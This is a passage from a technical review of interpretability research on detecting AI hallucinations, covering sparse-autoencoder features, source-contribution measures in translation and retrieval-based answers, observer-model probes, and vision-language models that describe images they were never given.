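Here $s$ is the typical reconstruction error on training data and $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ activates there. A feature active half the time contributes nothing, while the activation of a feature seen once in 1,000 cases is multiplied by about 6.9. These are the average scores for the small model:

| Text | Energy score |
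|---|---|
| Children's stories, correctly spelled | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Children's stories, half the words with typos | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

Shakespeare's plays scored higher than stories with typos in half their words. The plays are meaningful, but they are very different from the children's stories the model learned from. This suggests the score measures distance from the training data, whether or not the input has content. The pattern was nearly identical when Suresh and colleagues retrained the SAE from three other random starting points, so these overall scores are more stable than individual features.

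They also tried to correct the unusual activations. Some of their prompts were jailbreaks, which are written to trick a model into breaking its safety rules. They fine-tuned Llama to move its SAE features on successful jailbreaks towards the average for unsuccessful ones. The jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, and accuracy on exam questions fell by only 0.09 percentage points. However, the model had refused the prompts used to compute that average, so the training may simply have taught it to refuse more jailbreaks.

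A second test used passages containing errors made by speech-recognition software. Training Llama to process these passages more like the originals raised its accuracy on questions about them from 49.5% to 58.3%. But accuracy on the originals rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the gain probably did not come from correcting a response to unfamiliar text. All the inputs in the 2026 study had usable content, so the study did not test the claim about noise.

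### From features to unsupported summaries

The evidence connecting features to hallucination comes from Suresh and colleagues' 2025 paper, in which Gemma 2B-IT, a small Google model, summarised 1,006 articles. A separate model, HHEM-2.1, scored each summary from 0 to 1 by how much of it the article did not support. A hallucination here is a statement that the article doesn't support, even if the statement is true.

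For each article, they recorded the highest activation of each of 16,384 SAE features across all tokens. A linear model predicted the summary's score from these values. The features from layer 11 explained about 27% of the variation in scores on held-out articles ($R^2 = 0.271$). The same features also predicted whether a score would be above or below the median with 73% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Features from layer 18 did not predict the scores better than chance.

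These results are hard to explain if the features are insensitive to the input. A feature with the same value on every article cannot help predict which summaries will contain unsupported claims, so the predictive features must vary between articles. They may reflect properties that make an article difficult to summarise. Length is an obvious candidate, because a feature's highest activation tends to be higher in a longer text. Suresh and colleagues do not compare their predictor with one that uses only length or topic.

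The method's accuracy also varied by task. It detected wrong answers to trivia questions with an AUC of 0.708, slightly better than the 0.689 of a method that compares several answers to the same question. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage, it reached only 0.539, close to chance, while the other method reached 0.664. This is a poor result for the hypothesis because CoQA is the closer test of whether features reveal that a model is ignoring a document.

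To test whether the features affect the summaries, Suresh and colleagues set to zero the ten features in layer 11 that most influenced the predictor. For the 252 summaries in the top quarter of hallucination scores, their average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. One original summary contained an invented completion date for a review of care homes in Wales, which the new version left out.

The drop is large but hard to interpret, for two reasons. First, Suresh and colleagues did not suppress ten random features for comparison. Second, they report the effect only for cases chosen for their high scores, and such scores tend to fall whenever a new summary is produced. Rerunning Gemma unchanged would have given the same text, because it always picked its most likely next token, but changing its activations can change the wording.

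A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the average score for all 1,006 summaries was 0.40, which is an invented figure, and that the scores of two differently worded summaries of the same article have a correlation of $r$. The expected new score for the worst quarter is then

$$0.40 + r\,(0.91 - 0.40).$$

With $r = 0.63$, this is 0.72, the same as the reported result, so the ten features may have no special connection to hallucination. Results for random features and for the other 754 summaries would show whether that is the case.

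The ranking is another reason for caution, because it measures how much a feature contributes to the prediction but ignores the direction. Some of the ten may therefore be associated with fewer unsupported claims. Suresh and colleagues also do not say whether they chose the features on one set of articles and tested them on another. A summary can also get a better score by saying less. For example, the new summary of the Welsh review only states what the passage is about and names the commissioner.

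### Transcripts of audio without speech

Recordings without speech are a more natural example of input without usable content. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used transcription model, sometimes produces fluent sentences from them. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two versions on 26,963 recordings of street sounds, background noise and similar audio. The small version hallucinated on 72.6% of the recordings and the large version on 86.9%.

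These figures depend on Whisper's built-in filter, which discards a transcript if the model assigns low probability both to speech being present and to the words it transcribed. Aparin and colleagues count every recording that gets past the filter as a hallucination, without checking what the transcript says. Some recordings in one collection contained voices or music, but removing them lowered the collection's hallucination rate only slightly, from 81.9% to 80.8% for the small model and from 75.0% to 73.6% for the large one.

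They then changed SAE features in Whisper's encoder, which processes the audio. Adjusting 25 features in the encoder's last layer reduced the small model's hallucination rate from 72.6% to 14.1%, while the word error rate on clear English speech rose slightly, from 3.5% to 4.5%. On one set of Chinese recordings, however, the share of wrong characters rose from 22% to 79%. The same kind of edit in the first layer reduced the hallucination rate to 0.9% but raised the English word error rate to 124%, meaning more errors than words. A damaged model can therefore appear to hallucinate less, and comparisons with random features would be as useful here as they would be for Gemma.

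The Chinese results give direct evidence that SAEs distort unfamiliar activations. Passing the small model's activations through the SAE without changing any features raised the error rate on the Chinese recordings from 22.0% to 30.4%, on average across layers. On clear English speech, the error rate rose only from 3.5% to 3.7%. Aparin and colleagues suggest that this is because the SAE had not been trained on Chinese speech. An SAE trained on natural text could similarly distort the activations from shuffled text.

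Whisper's hallucinations also depend on the input audio. Before editing any features, Aparin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on them to predict which recordings without speech would get past the filter. Averaged over layers, its AUC on new recordings was 0.74 for the small model and 0.80 for the large one, and 50 to 100 features were enough for nearly all of this performance. As with the article summaries, the classifier could not have made these predictions if the features had been the same for every recording. Aparin and colleagues attribute the hallucinations to Whisper's training data, in which silence, music and background noise were sometimes paired with unrelated text. If they are right, the model learned to associate certain sounds with unrelated sentences, so its transcripts of those sounds depend on the input even though nobody spoke the words.

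## Does ignoring the source text reveal a hallucination?

Machine translation systems sometimes write fluent sentences unrelated to the source text. In an example from *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022), a sentence about the view from a window is translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." If a hallucination is output detached from its source, the source should have had little influence on it, and measuring that influence should reveal the hallucination.

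A translation model chooses each new token using both the source sentence and the words it has already written. It may be able to continue from those words alone, since "The staff were very" has likely endings whatever the source is about. Researchers therefore estimate the source's share of the influence on each new token, called the source contribution. This measures how much the output depends on the input, without examining any particular feature.

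### Two ways to compute the source's share

Layer-wise relevance propagation gives the predicted token a total relevance of 1 and passes it backwards through the network. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, use a version that counts only positive contributions. Leaving aside constant terms, neuron $i$ receives this much relevance from neuron $j$ in the layer above:

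$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{\max(0, z_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0, z_{kj})}\,R_j.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight connecting it to $j$. If three neurons feed 3, 1 and −2 into a fourth, they receive 75%, 25% and 0% of its relevance. At the input, the relevance of the source tokens $x_i$ and of the tokens already written $y_j$ adds up to 1:

$$\sum_i R_t(x_i) + \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j) = 1.$$

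The first sum is the source contribution at step $t$.

ALTI+, a method from Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, works forwards. It writes the output $h$ of each attention block as a sum of vectors $u_j$, one for each token that the block reads. A vector close to the whole sum gets a large contribution:

$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert h\rVert_1 - \lVert h - u_j\rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert h\rVert_1 - \lVert h - u_k\rVert_1)},$$

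where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose $h = (3, 1)$, with $(3, 0)$ coming from a source token and $(0, 1)$ from a word already written. The distances from $h$ are 1 and 3, so the contributions are 75% and 25%. ALTI+ multiplies these contributions along every path through the layers and adds up the paths. It leaves out the decoder's MLP layers and the final step that turns activations into word probabilities, so it cannot explain why the model preferred one word to another.

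Both methods divide up influence among the inputs, but they cannot show what the model would have written from a different source. A high source contribution may also come from the wrong source words.

### Induced and natural hallucinations

Hallucinated translations are rare, and automatic quality scores are poor at finding them, so early researchers caused them deliberately. Ferrando and colleagues inserted a token for an unknown word into the model's partial translation. They counted the result as a hallucination if the finished translation's overlap with a human one dropped from reasonable to almost none. The source contribution fell, as expected. But inserting the token altered the partial translation, which could itself have changed how much the model relied on that text relative to the source.

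Xu and colleagues damaged the source instead, by misspelling words, capitalising them or inserting a token at the start. They collected 2,200 cases in which this turned a reasonable English–Chinese translation into an unrelated one. The source contribution was slightly higher in the unrelated translations than in the original ones, by about 0.1, which contradicts the idea that hallucinating models ignore the source.

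The way the source contributed was more revealing. Different source words mattered at different steps in normal translations, while in the hallucinations a few source words, mostly near the start of the sentence, dominated throughout. Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier on these patterns and tested it on natural hallucinations in which large parts of the translation were unrelated to the source. Its AUC was 0.914 for German–English and 0.965 for English–Chinese. Without the measures of how much the pattern changed from step to step, the AUC fell to 0.766 and 0.800.

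The classifier's inputs don't include the overall size of the source contribution, so the method detects translations that depend on the source abnormally, whether or not they depend on it less. The test sets contained far more hallucinations than normal use would. On 10,000 ordinary news sentences, 9 of the classifier's 20 most confident detections were real hallucinations.

Dale and colleagues tested ALTI+ on natural hallucinations, using a collection by Guerreiro and colleagues. Ten earlier detection methods had flagged 3,415 of 1.8 million German–English translations as suspicious. Professional annotators judged 323 of them to be hallucinations, meaning severe errors detached from the source, and found lesser errors in another 1,044. The table gives the AUC of three detectors.

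| Detector | What it measures | All hallucinations | Fully detached only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | The translation model's confidence in its own output | 0.830 | 0.935 |
| ALTI+ | Source contribution, averaged over the translation | 0.849 | 0.987 |
| LaBSE | Similarity in meaning, according to a separate model | 0.917 | 0.985 |

ALTI+ was excellent at detecting translations in which nothing came from the source, but hardly better than log-probability at detecting hallucinations in general. Dale and colleagues suggest that this is because the score averages the source's contribution over all the words. Suppose the source contributes 60% to a supported word and 20% to an unsupported one (invented figures). A fully detached translation then averages 20%, but a translation with a third of its words unsupported averages 47%, much closer to the 60% of a faithful translation. In the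 real data, the scores of partly detached translations had two peaks, one near the fully detached translations and one near ordinary errors.

ALTI+ would also be less useful in practice than its AUC of 0.849 suggests. To catch 90% of all hallucinations, it would have to flag about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations, and only 12.5% of those would be hallucinations, compared with 9.5% of the whole collection. At the same detection rate, log-probability did slightly better, with 13.9%. LaBSE reached 25.9% by comparing the source with the translation, without any access to the translation model.

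### Sentences in answers based on retrieved passages

Many chatbots answer questions from passages that a search system has retrieved, and a hallucination is then a statement that the passages do not support. Bouke tested whether such statements are less sensitive to the removal of the passages. A language model called the scorer reads a finished answer twice, once with the passages and once without them. For a sentence $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, the likelihood gap is

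$$\text{gap}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{P_{\text{with}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{without}}(y_t)},$$

where $P_{\text{with}}$ and $P_{\text{without}}$ are the probabilities that the scorer gives each token in the two readings, based on the text before it.

If the scorer gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 with Marta's note and 0.10 without it, that token adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the sum. A small gap marks a sentence as suspicious. Earlier researchers had used the same contrast for whole answers and summaries, and Bouke tested it sentence by sentence.

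He used three benchmarks. RAGTruth contains summaries, descriptions of structured data and answers to questions, TofuEval contains meeting summaries, and RAGBench contains short answers. The table gives the AUC for detecting unsupported sentences. The rows that need a scorer use the largest of the six he tried, which has 14 billion parameters.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
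| Likelihood gap, no training | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Classifier using several removal scores, fluency and length | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

Across the six scorers, the gap's AUC on RAGTruth ranged from 0.717 to 0.745, so a small scorer does almost as well as a large one. Averaging caused the same problem as in translation. Giving every sentence the gap of its whole answer lowered the AUC from 0.745 to 0.690. For finding answers with at least one unsupported sentence, using the lowest sentence gap instead of the answer's average raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.814.

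ContextCite also deletes parts of the input, choosing random sets of passages. It then fits a linear formula to the results and gives each passage a weight for its effect on a sentence. Bouke used the largest positive weight as a measure of support. These scores correlated strongly with his own (0.66 to 0.84), which is unsurprising because both methods measure how the model responds when text is removed.

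The judge and MiniCheck instead read the source and assess whether it supports the sentence. Adding Bouke's sensitivity scores to them on RAGTruth brought no significant improvement. The judge's AUC went from 0.853 to 0.844, and MiniCheck's from 0.831 to 0.832. The scores did help weaker fact-checkers, by 0.03 to 0.07. Sensitivity to the source therefore seems to be a substitute for checking support that takes less computation but adds little once a good checker has read the whole source. The gap with the smallest scorer took about a forty-seventh of the judge's computation.

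Bouke attributes the poor results on RAGBench to the scorer's ability to produce many short factual answers from memory. The passage then adds little to the answer's probability, even if it fully supports the answer. The classifier had an AUC of 0.800 on RAGTruth's question-answering task, so question answering itself is not the problem. RAGBench also has longer passages, and Bouke had to truncate about a quarter of its cases, which may have removed some of the evidence.

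He identifies two further ways the method fails. One is topic priming. Marta's note makes "She plans to visit the Louvre" more likely even though it doesn't mention her plans, so that unsupported sentence can have a large gap and go undetected. The other is duplicated evidence, which toy feature A illustrates. With duplicated evidence, removing single passages makes supported sentences look suspicious, but the likelihood gap avoids this problem by removing all the passages at once.

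None of the six scorers wrote the answers it scored. The gap measures how much the *scorer's* predictions depend on the passages, which Bouke notes may not match what the original model used.

### Signals inside the model that wrote the answer

Other detectors look inside the model for signs that it is using the context as it writes. The simplest sign is attention. According to *LEMON* (2026), the Lookback Lens of Chuang and colleagues compares each attention head's average attention to prompt tokens with its average attention to the answer tokens so far. A low share for the prompt suggests hallucination. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that using this signal to choose between possible continuations reduced hallucinations in summaries by 9.6%.

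However, a model can pay high attention to the source without using it. Ferrando and colleagues found that when translation models relied on the words they had already written, they put a lot of attention on the token marking the end of the source sentence. That token carries almost no information, so attending to it is a way of ignoring the source. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that a few prompt tokens can attract most of the attention while the model fails to use the rest effectively.

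Averaging attention over all positions in a text can also mislead. *HaloProbe* (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images. On average, attention to the image was higher when the model named real objects than when it named invented ones. But at most individual positions in the description, attention was higher for invented objects. The overall difference arose because real and invented objects tend to appear at different points in the text.

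In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure what a model takes from the passages and what it adds from memory. To give each attention head a context score, they took the 10% of passage tokens it attends to most and compared their final-layer activations with those at the token being written. To measure what the model adds from memory, they converted the activations before and after each MLP layer into next-word probabilities and measured how much the layer changed them. In Llama2-7B, 1,006 of 1,024 heads had higher average context scores on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. Hallucinations came less from failing to attend to the right passage than from losing the information afterwards, which is another reason not to equate attention with use.

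The parametric score is harder to interpret because it measures how much an MLP layer changes the prediction, and the layer could be working on information that attention has just copied from the passage. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object in *LUMINA* that the ReDeEP experiments linked the scores to hallucination but did not show that the scores measure use of the context or of memory.

Yeh and colleagues' own detector measures context use by replacing the retrieved documents with random ones and measuring how far the next-word predictions move. For parametric knowledge, it measures how late in the network the prediction settles. They confirmed that the context score was higher with documents than without them, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. But with more than 65,000 tokens, even a small average difference would be statistically significant, so these results are weak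 evidence of how well the score works for any single answer.

On RAGTruth, LUMINA's AUC ranged from 0.745 to 0.857 across four models, and ReDeEP's from 0.727 to 0.806. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues retested both in October 2026, in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, on question answering and two sets of news summaries. The AUCs were much lower, at 0.54 to 0.71 for LUMINA and 0.57 to 0.72 for ReDeEP. They scored each task separately, which probably explains part of the drop. Hallucination rates differ greatly between RAGTruth's tasks, so when the tasks are scored together, a detector gets a higher AUC just by telling them apart.

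Kuleshova and colleagues also propose a different measure of context use. A model's last step converts activations into logits, and some directions in the activations hardly affect the result. They take the 5% of directions with the least effect, which they call the dark space, and compute the share of an activation's length that lies there:

$$\text{DMR}(h) = \frac{\lVert P_{\text{dark}}\,h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

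$P_{\text{dark}}$ keeps only the part of $h$ in the dark space. To test whether this part affects the use of context, the researchers shuffled it between token positions in four layers of Qwen3-8B. When questions came with passages that contradicted well-known facts, shuffling reduced the share of cases in which the model preferred the passage's answer from 0.88 to 0.22. On factual questions without a passage, it reduced accuracy by at most 0.02. Shuffling a different set of directions, chosen to do equal damage on ordinary text, lowered the preference for the passage's answer only to 0.81 but cut factual accuracy by 0.14 to 0.17. The effect of shuffling the dark part was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the preference for the passage's answer fell from 0.83 to 0.65. In both models, moderately enlarging the dark part increased the use of context, and shrinking it reduced it.

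This is better evidence that an internal quantity affects reliance on the source than there is for the ReDeEP and LUMINA scores. Yet DarkLens, the detector that combines the ratio with ReDeEP's parametric score, had an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.77. The results don't show whether the ratio is a noisy measure for individual answers or reliance on the source is only loosely related to whether an answer is supported.

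### Detection by a model that did not write the answer

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (October 2026) used activations from a separate model, the observer, instead of the model that wrote the answer. The observer processes the passages, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. They averaged its middle-layer activations over the answer's tokens and gave the result to a linear classifier, which they trained on 15,090 labelled answers from RAGTruth. On 2,700 other answers by six models, including GPT-4, the classifier's AUC was 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the observer.

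Mixing the six models' answers makes the task easier, because their hallucination rates range from 9.3% to 55.8%. When Rathmayr and colleagues computed the AUC for each writing model separately, the average for the largest observer was 0.857. The classifier does not seem to need training data from a particular writing model, since leaving one out lowered the AUC by at most about 0.02. Answer length does not explain the result, because the AUC was still 0.881 among answers of similar length.

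The table compares this observer with the two earlier detectors on answers by the same models in RAGTruth.

| Model that wrote the answers | ReDeEP, same model | LUMINA, same model | Classifier on a separate observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.727 | 0.765 | 0.842 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.806 | 0.857 | 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.762 | 0.769 | 0.886 |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifier learned from thousands of labelled answers while the other two methods compute fixed scores. Rathmayr and colleagues did not train the same classifier on the writing model's own activations, so their results don't show how much worse detection gets without access to them. On summaries from another benchmark, the classifier's AUC dropped to 0.643–0.704, which suggests that training on labels had partly taught it patterns specific to RAGTruth's texts or annotators.

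The observers did much worse, with an AUC of 0.418 to 0.728, when Rathmayr and colleagues just asked them whether any part of the answer lacked support. The researchers tried only one prompt and did not tune it, so better prompting might close some of the gap. Bouke's judge, which also only read and assessed the text, reached 0.853 on individual RAGTruth sentences.

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, found something similar with seven readers of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their best AUCs on RAGTruth were 0.814 to 0.837, with little advantage for the larger readers. One of their 18 signals was the score from HHEM-2.1, the model that Suresh and colleagues used to grade summaries, so these results don't depend on the readers' activations alone. But in one part of the classifier, two signals accounted for more than 88%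 of the importance, the amount of attention the reader gave to the source and how widely it spread that attention. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) also found that a reader's attention can help, with significant improvements in 6 of 12 combinations of reader and data set.

These results change how we should interpret detectors that work inside the writing model. When a model only reads the finished answer, its attention to the source can reflect how the answer relates to the source, but not what another model did while writing it. Attention inside the writing model may predict hallucinations for the same reason. Yeh and colleagues' results are consistent with this. LUMINA did at least as well when Llama2-7B scored Llama3-8B's answers as when Llama3-8B scored its own.

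Suppose two models read Marta's note and both write "Marta is staying in Paris." One took the city from the note, and the other would have named Paris whatever the note said. An observer gives both answers the same score because they are identical. To tell the models apart, an experimenter has to replace "Paris" with "Rome" in the note and have both models answer again.

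## What do models do when the image is missing?

When the evidence is a picture, the experimenter can simply leave it out, which is an easier test than editing a note. A vision-language model converts an image into a series of vectors and processes them alongside the words of the question. Without the image, nothing in the input can support a claim about what it shows.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, without attaching a picture or mentioning that one was missing. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture in over 60% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked the same question about a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and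 colleagues call this the mirage effect, and it is a form of confabulation even if the answer happens to be right.

The mirage rate depends on the prompt. GPT-5 graded the replies and counted one as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. A common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Models acknowledged the missing image more often in chat applications than through the companies' programming interfaces, but this difference disappeared when the prompt included a line falsely stating that one file was attached. With such a line, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed diseases more often than it reported normal findings, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses.

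All these models date from 2025. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, June 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. A quarter of the inputs paired a question with the right image. The rest used a black image, an unrelated image from the same field or one from a different field. Models answered when they should have declined on 57.3–75.0% of all inputs. Only 75% of the inputs called for declining, so even the model with the lowest rate answered about 76% of those. A black or unrelated image is still an input, so the choice of replacement image matters here too, and these rates are not comparable with those for a missing attachment.

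### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six image and video benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, though some of this is luck. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 25%, and GPT-5.1 kept only 45% of its accuracy above that level.

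Without the image, a model can answer only from the text, from memory or by guessing. Asadi and colleagues tested how much a benchmark's wording can reveal by fine-tuning a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every vision-language model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

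GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt acknowledged that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in 5 and equal in 2. It also fell on two medical and biological benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if an image were present, and reasons more conservatively when it knows that it is guessing. But an instruction to guess may simply make a model less thorough. Asking for a guess with the image present would test this. Asadi and colleagues made the comparison on only one model and did not look at its activations.

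Benchmark designers can screen out questions that do not need the image. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed or rewrote such questions, then ran 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with and without images. With images, the best model answered 54.9% correctly. They measured accuracy separately from how often models said the image was missing, because the prompt asked for an answer and a model could give one without assuming that an image was there.

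### When the answer stays the same

A model may use an image even if its output barely shifts without it, although Asadi and colleagues write that such systems are "by definition" not grounding their reasoning in the image. Suppose Marta attaches a photograph and asks, "Which city is this Eiffel Tower in?" A model may answer "Paris" with or without the photograph. When given the photograph, it may have ignored it, or it may have recognised the streets around the tower, which would have been enough without the name. In the second case, either the question or the photograph is enough for the answer, just as either of the two mentions of Paris is enough to activate toy feature A.

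Marta can distinguish these possibilities by swapping in a photograph of the tower's half-size replica in Las Vegas. If the answer changes to "Las Vegas", it depends on the photograph. If the answer is still "Paris", the model is probably relying on the question, though it may have mistaken the replica for the original.

Comparing the overall mix of answers to many questions is an even weaker test. If half of a set of X-rays show pneumonia, a model that reads them perfectly will answer "pneumonia" half the time, and so will one that flips a coin.

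The benchmark results contain better evidence that models use images. Asadi and colleagues removed from MMMU-Pro every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of 1,730 questions. With images, the models answered 67–73% of these correctly, so the images must have changed many of their answers. On a similar selection of microscopy questions, accuracy was only 15–23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the images helped little there, at least on questions the models could not answer from the text alone.

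### A false image or no image at all

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages in the activations of two open models while an image was present. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image (cosine similarity above 0.7 between word counts). They labelled it non-mirage-like if the model, without the image, said that it could not answer or was uncertain. They set aside cases in which the model answered confidently but differently with and without the image.

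To control for the subject, they paraphrased each question four times and looked for pairs in which one version produced a mirage-like response and the other did not. Each pair has the same image and nearly the same question. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to predict the label. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on three benchmarks, where guessing would score 50.

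| Model and what the classifier reads | Radiology (VQA-RAD) | College subjects (MMMU-Pro) | Medicine (MedXpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, words of the response | 61.9 | 57.7 | 66.7 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, activations with the image | 75.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, change in activations when the image is added | 97.4 | 90.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3 (32B), words of the response | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |
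| Qwen3 (32B), activations with the image | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3 (32B), change in activations when the image is added | 96.0 | 79.4 | 76.2 |

The highest scores are the hardest to interpret. A probe on the change in activations also uses the run without the image, and the activations probably include those for the model's reply. If the model replies that no image is available, the probe nearly has the label already. The probes that use only the run with the image are a fairer test, and they beat the word-based classifier by 1 to 13 percentage points. The labels also have the same problem as the example of Marta's photograph, since an answer that stays the same when the image is removed may still have come from the image.

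Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it builds a false image in its activations and answers as if it had seen it. Their evidence is indirect, and it is clearest for the radiology questions. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the radiology questions that produced mirages as needing an image, compared with 58% and 50% on the other two benchmarks. Ovis2.5-2B was also less likely to answer correctly when given the text of the radiology questions than when given only the prompt "What is the answer?" If the text didn't help but the model still described a scan, it may have been relying on a false image.

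However, a habit of writing standard radiology phrases would produce the same pattern. Ben-Levi and colleagues also found that probes were no more accurate when trained separately on questions that needed an image and questions that did not, which counts against the simplest version of the split. They call the split a hypothesis and note that nobody has tested it by steering, ablating or patching the activations. One such test would be to suppress features for the supposed false image, such as "shadow on the lung", and check whether the diagnosis changes.

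If false images exist, they most likely depend on the question. A request to interpret a chest X-ray would lead the model to represent lungs, while a question about a painting would lead it to represent a Giotto. A "shadow on the lung" feature could therefore be insensitive to the image and highly sensitive to the word "X-ray".

### Why training allows mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training objective. Models learn by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct answer. For a question $Q$, an image $V$ and an answer $A$, the best model that ignores images has a higher average loss than the best model overall, by exactly

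$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^{*} = I(A; V \mid Q).$$

The right-hand side measures how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the question is what colour a banana is, and 99% of the bananas in the training images are yellow and the rest green. Ignoring the image then adds only 0.056 to the average loss. If half were green, it would add 0.693. When the text predicts the answer well, training therefore only weakly favours using the image.

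Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss says nothing about how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat p(v \mid q)\,dv.$$

Here $\hat p(v \mid q)$ is the probability of image $v$ given question $q$ in the training data. Averaging over images in this way would explain the bias towards disease, because people tend to ask about scans that show an abnormality. But the averaging is an assumption. The first equation is proved for the best possible models, and it does not show that real models ignore their images.

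Their fine-tuning experiments support the idea that ordinary training does not discourage mirages. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on black images and on wrong images from the same field and from other fields. Training it further on questions with the right images raised its mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Some of this increase may come from learning to answer directly, since telling the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 90%.

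Their remedy has two stages. The first trains the connection between the image encoder and the language model to match questions with the right images. The second, called support completion, pairs each training question with its right image and with the three kinds of invalid image, and trains the model to decline to answer when the image is invalid. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table gives averages over four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

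| Input and outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black image, mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image from another field, mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same field, mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image, model declines | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the reduction in mirages comes from the second stage. After the first stage alone, the mirage rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose to 73%. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images also did not help, leaving the rate at 77%. Training with correct and black images eliminated mirages on black images, but the model still produced them on 92% of the wrong images. It had apparently learned to recognise blackness, which doesn't require understanding the picture.

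A model that declines correctly could still be using the image only to decide whether to answer, and then answering from the text. Accuracy with the right images was 47.0% before training and 45.7–52.6% after it, so there is little sign that the model learned to read them better. The reported mirage rates are probably too high, because human checks showed that the automatic grader counted too many replies as mirages.

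### Tracing features back to the picture

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, tried to trace how parts of an image contribute to a word in the model's output. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features describe what the layer computes. They trained a transcoder for each layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. To score each feature, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of the word's logit along the feature's direction. They then added up the scores for each patch of the image.

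In their examples, removing the ten highest-scoring patches lowered the word's probability more than removing the ten selected using an SAE. As a control, they paired pictures with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" The method still ranked the patches, but removing the top ones had almost no effect on the answer. The control matters because gradient scores always produce a ranking, whether or not the answer depends on the image.

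The link to hallucination is weaker. Damianos and colleagues traced 100 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, and described each network of features with five numbers, such as the average length of its paths. A classifier using these numbers had an AUC of 0.68. Paths spanned an average of 64.5 tokens in hallucinated answers and 69.6 in correct ones. Longer paths may reach back to the image at the start of the prompt, but paths may also be longer because a word comes later in the answer. None of the five numbers measures how much of a path's influence came from the image.

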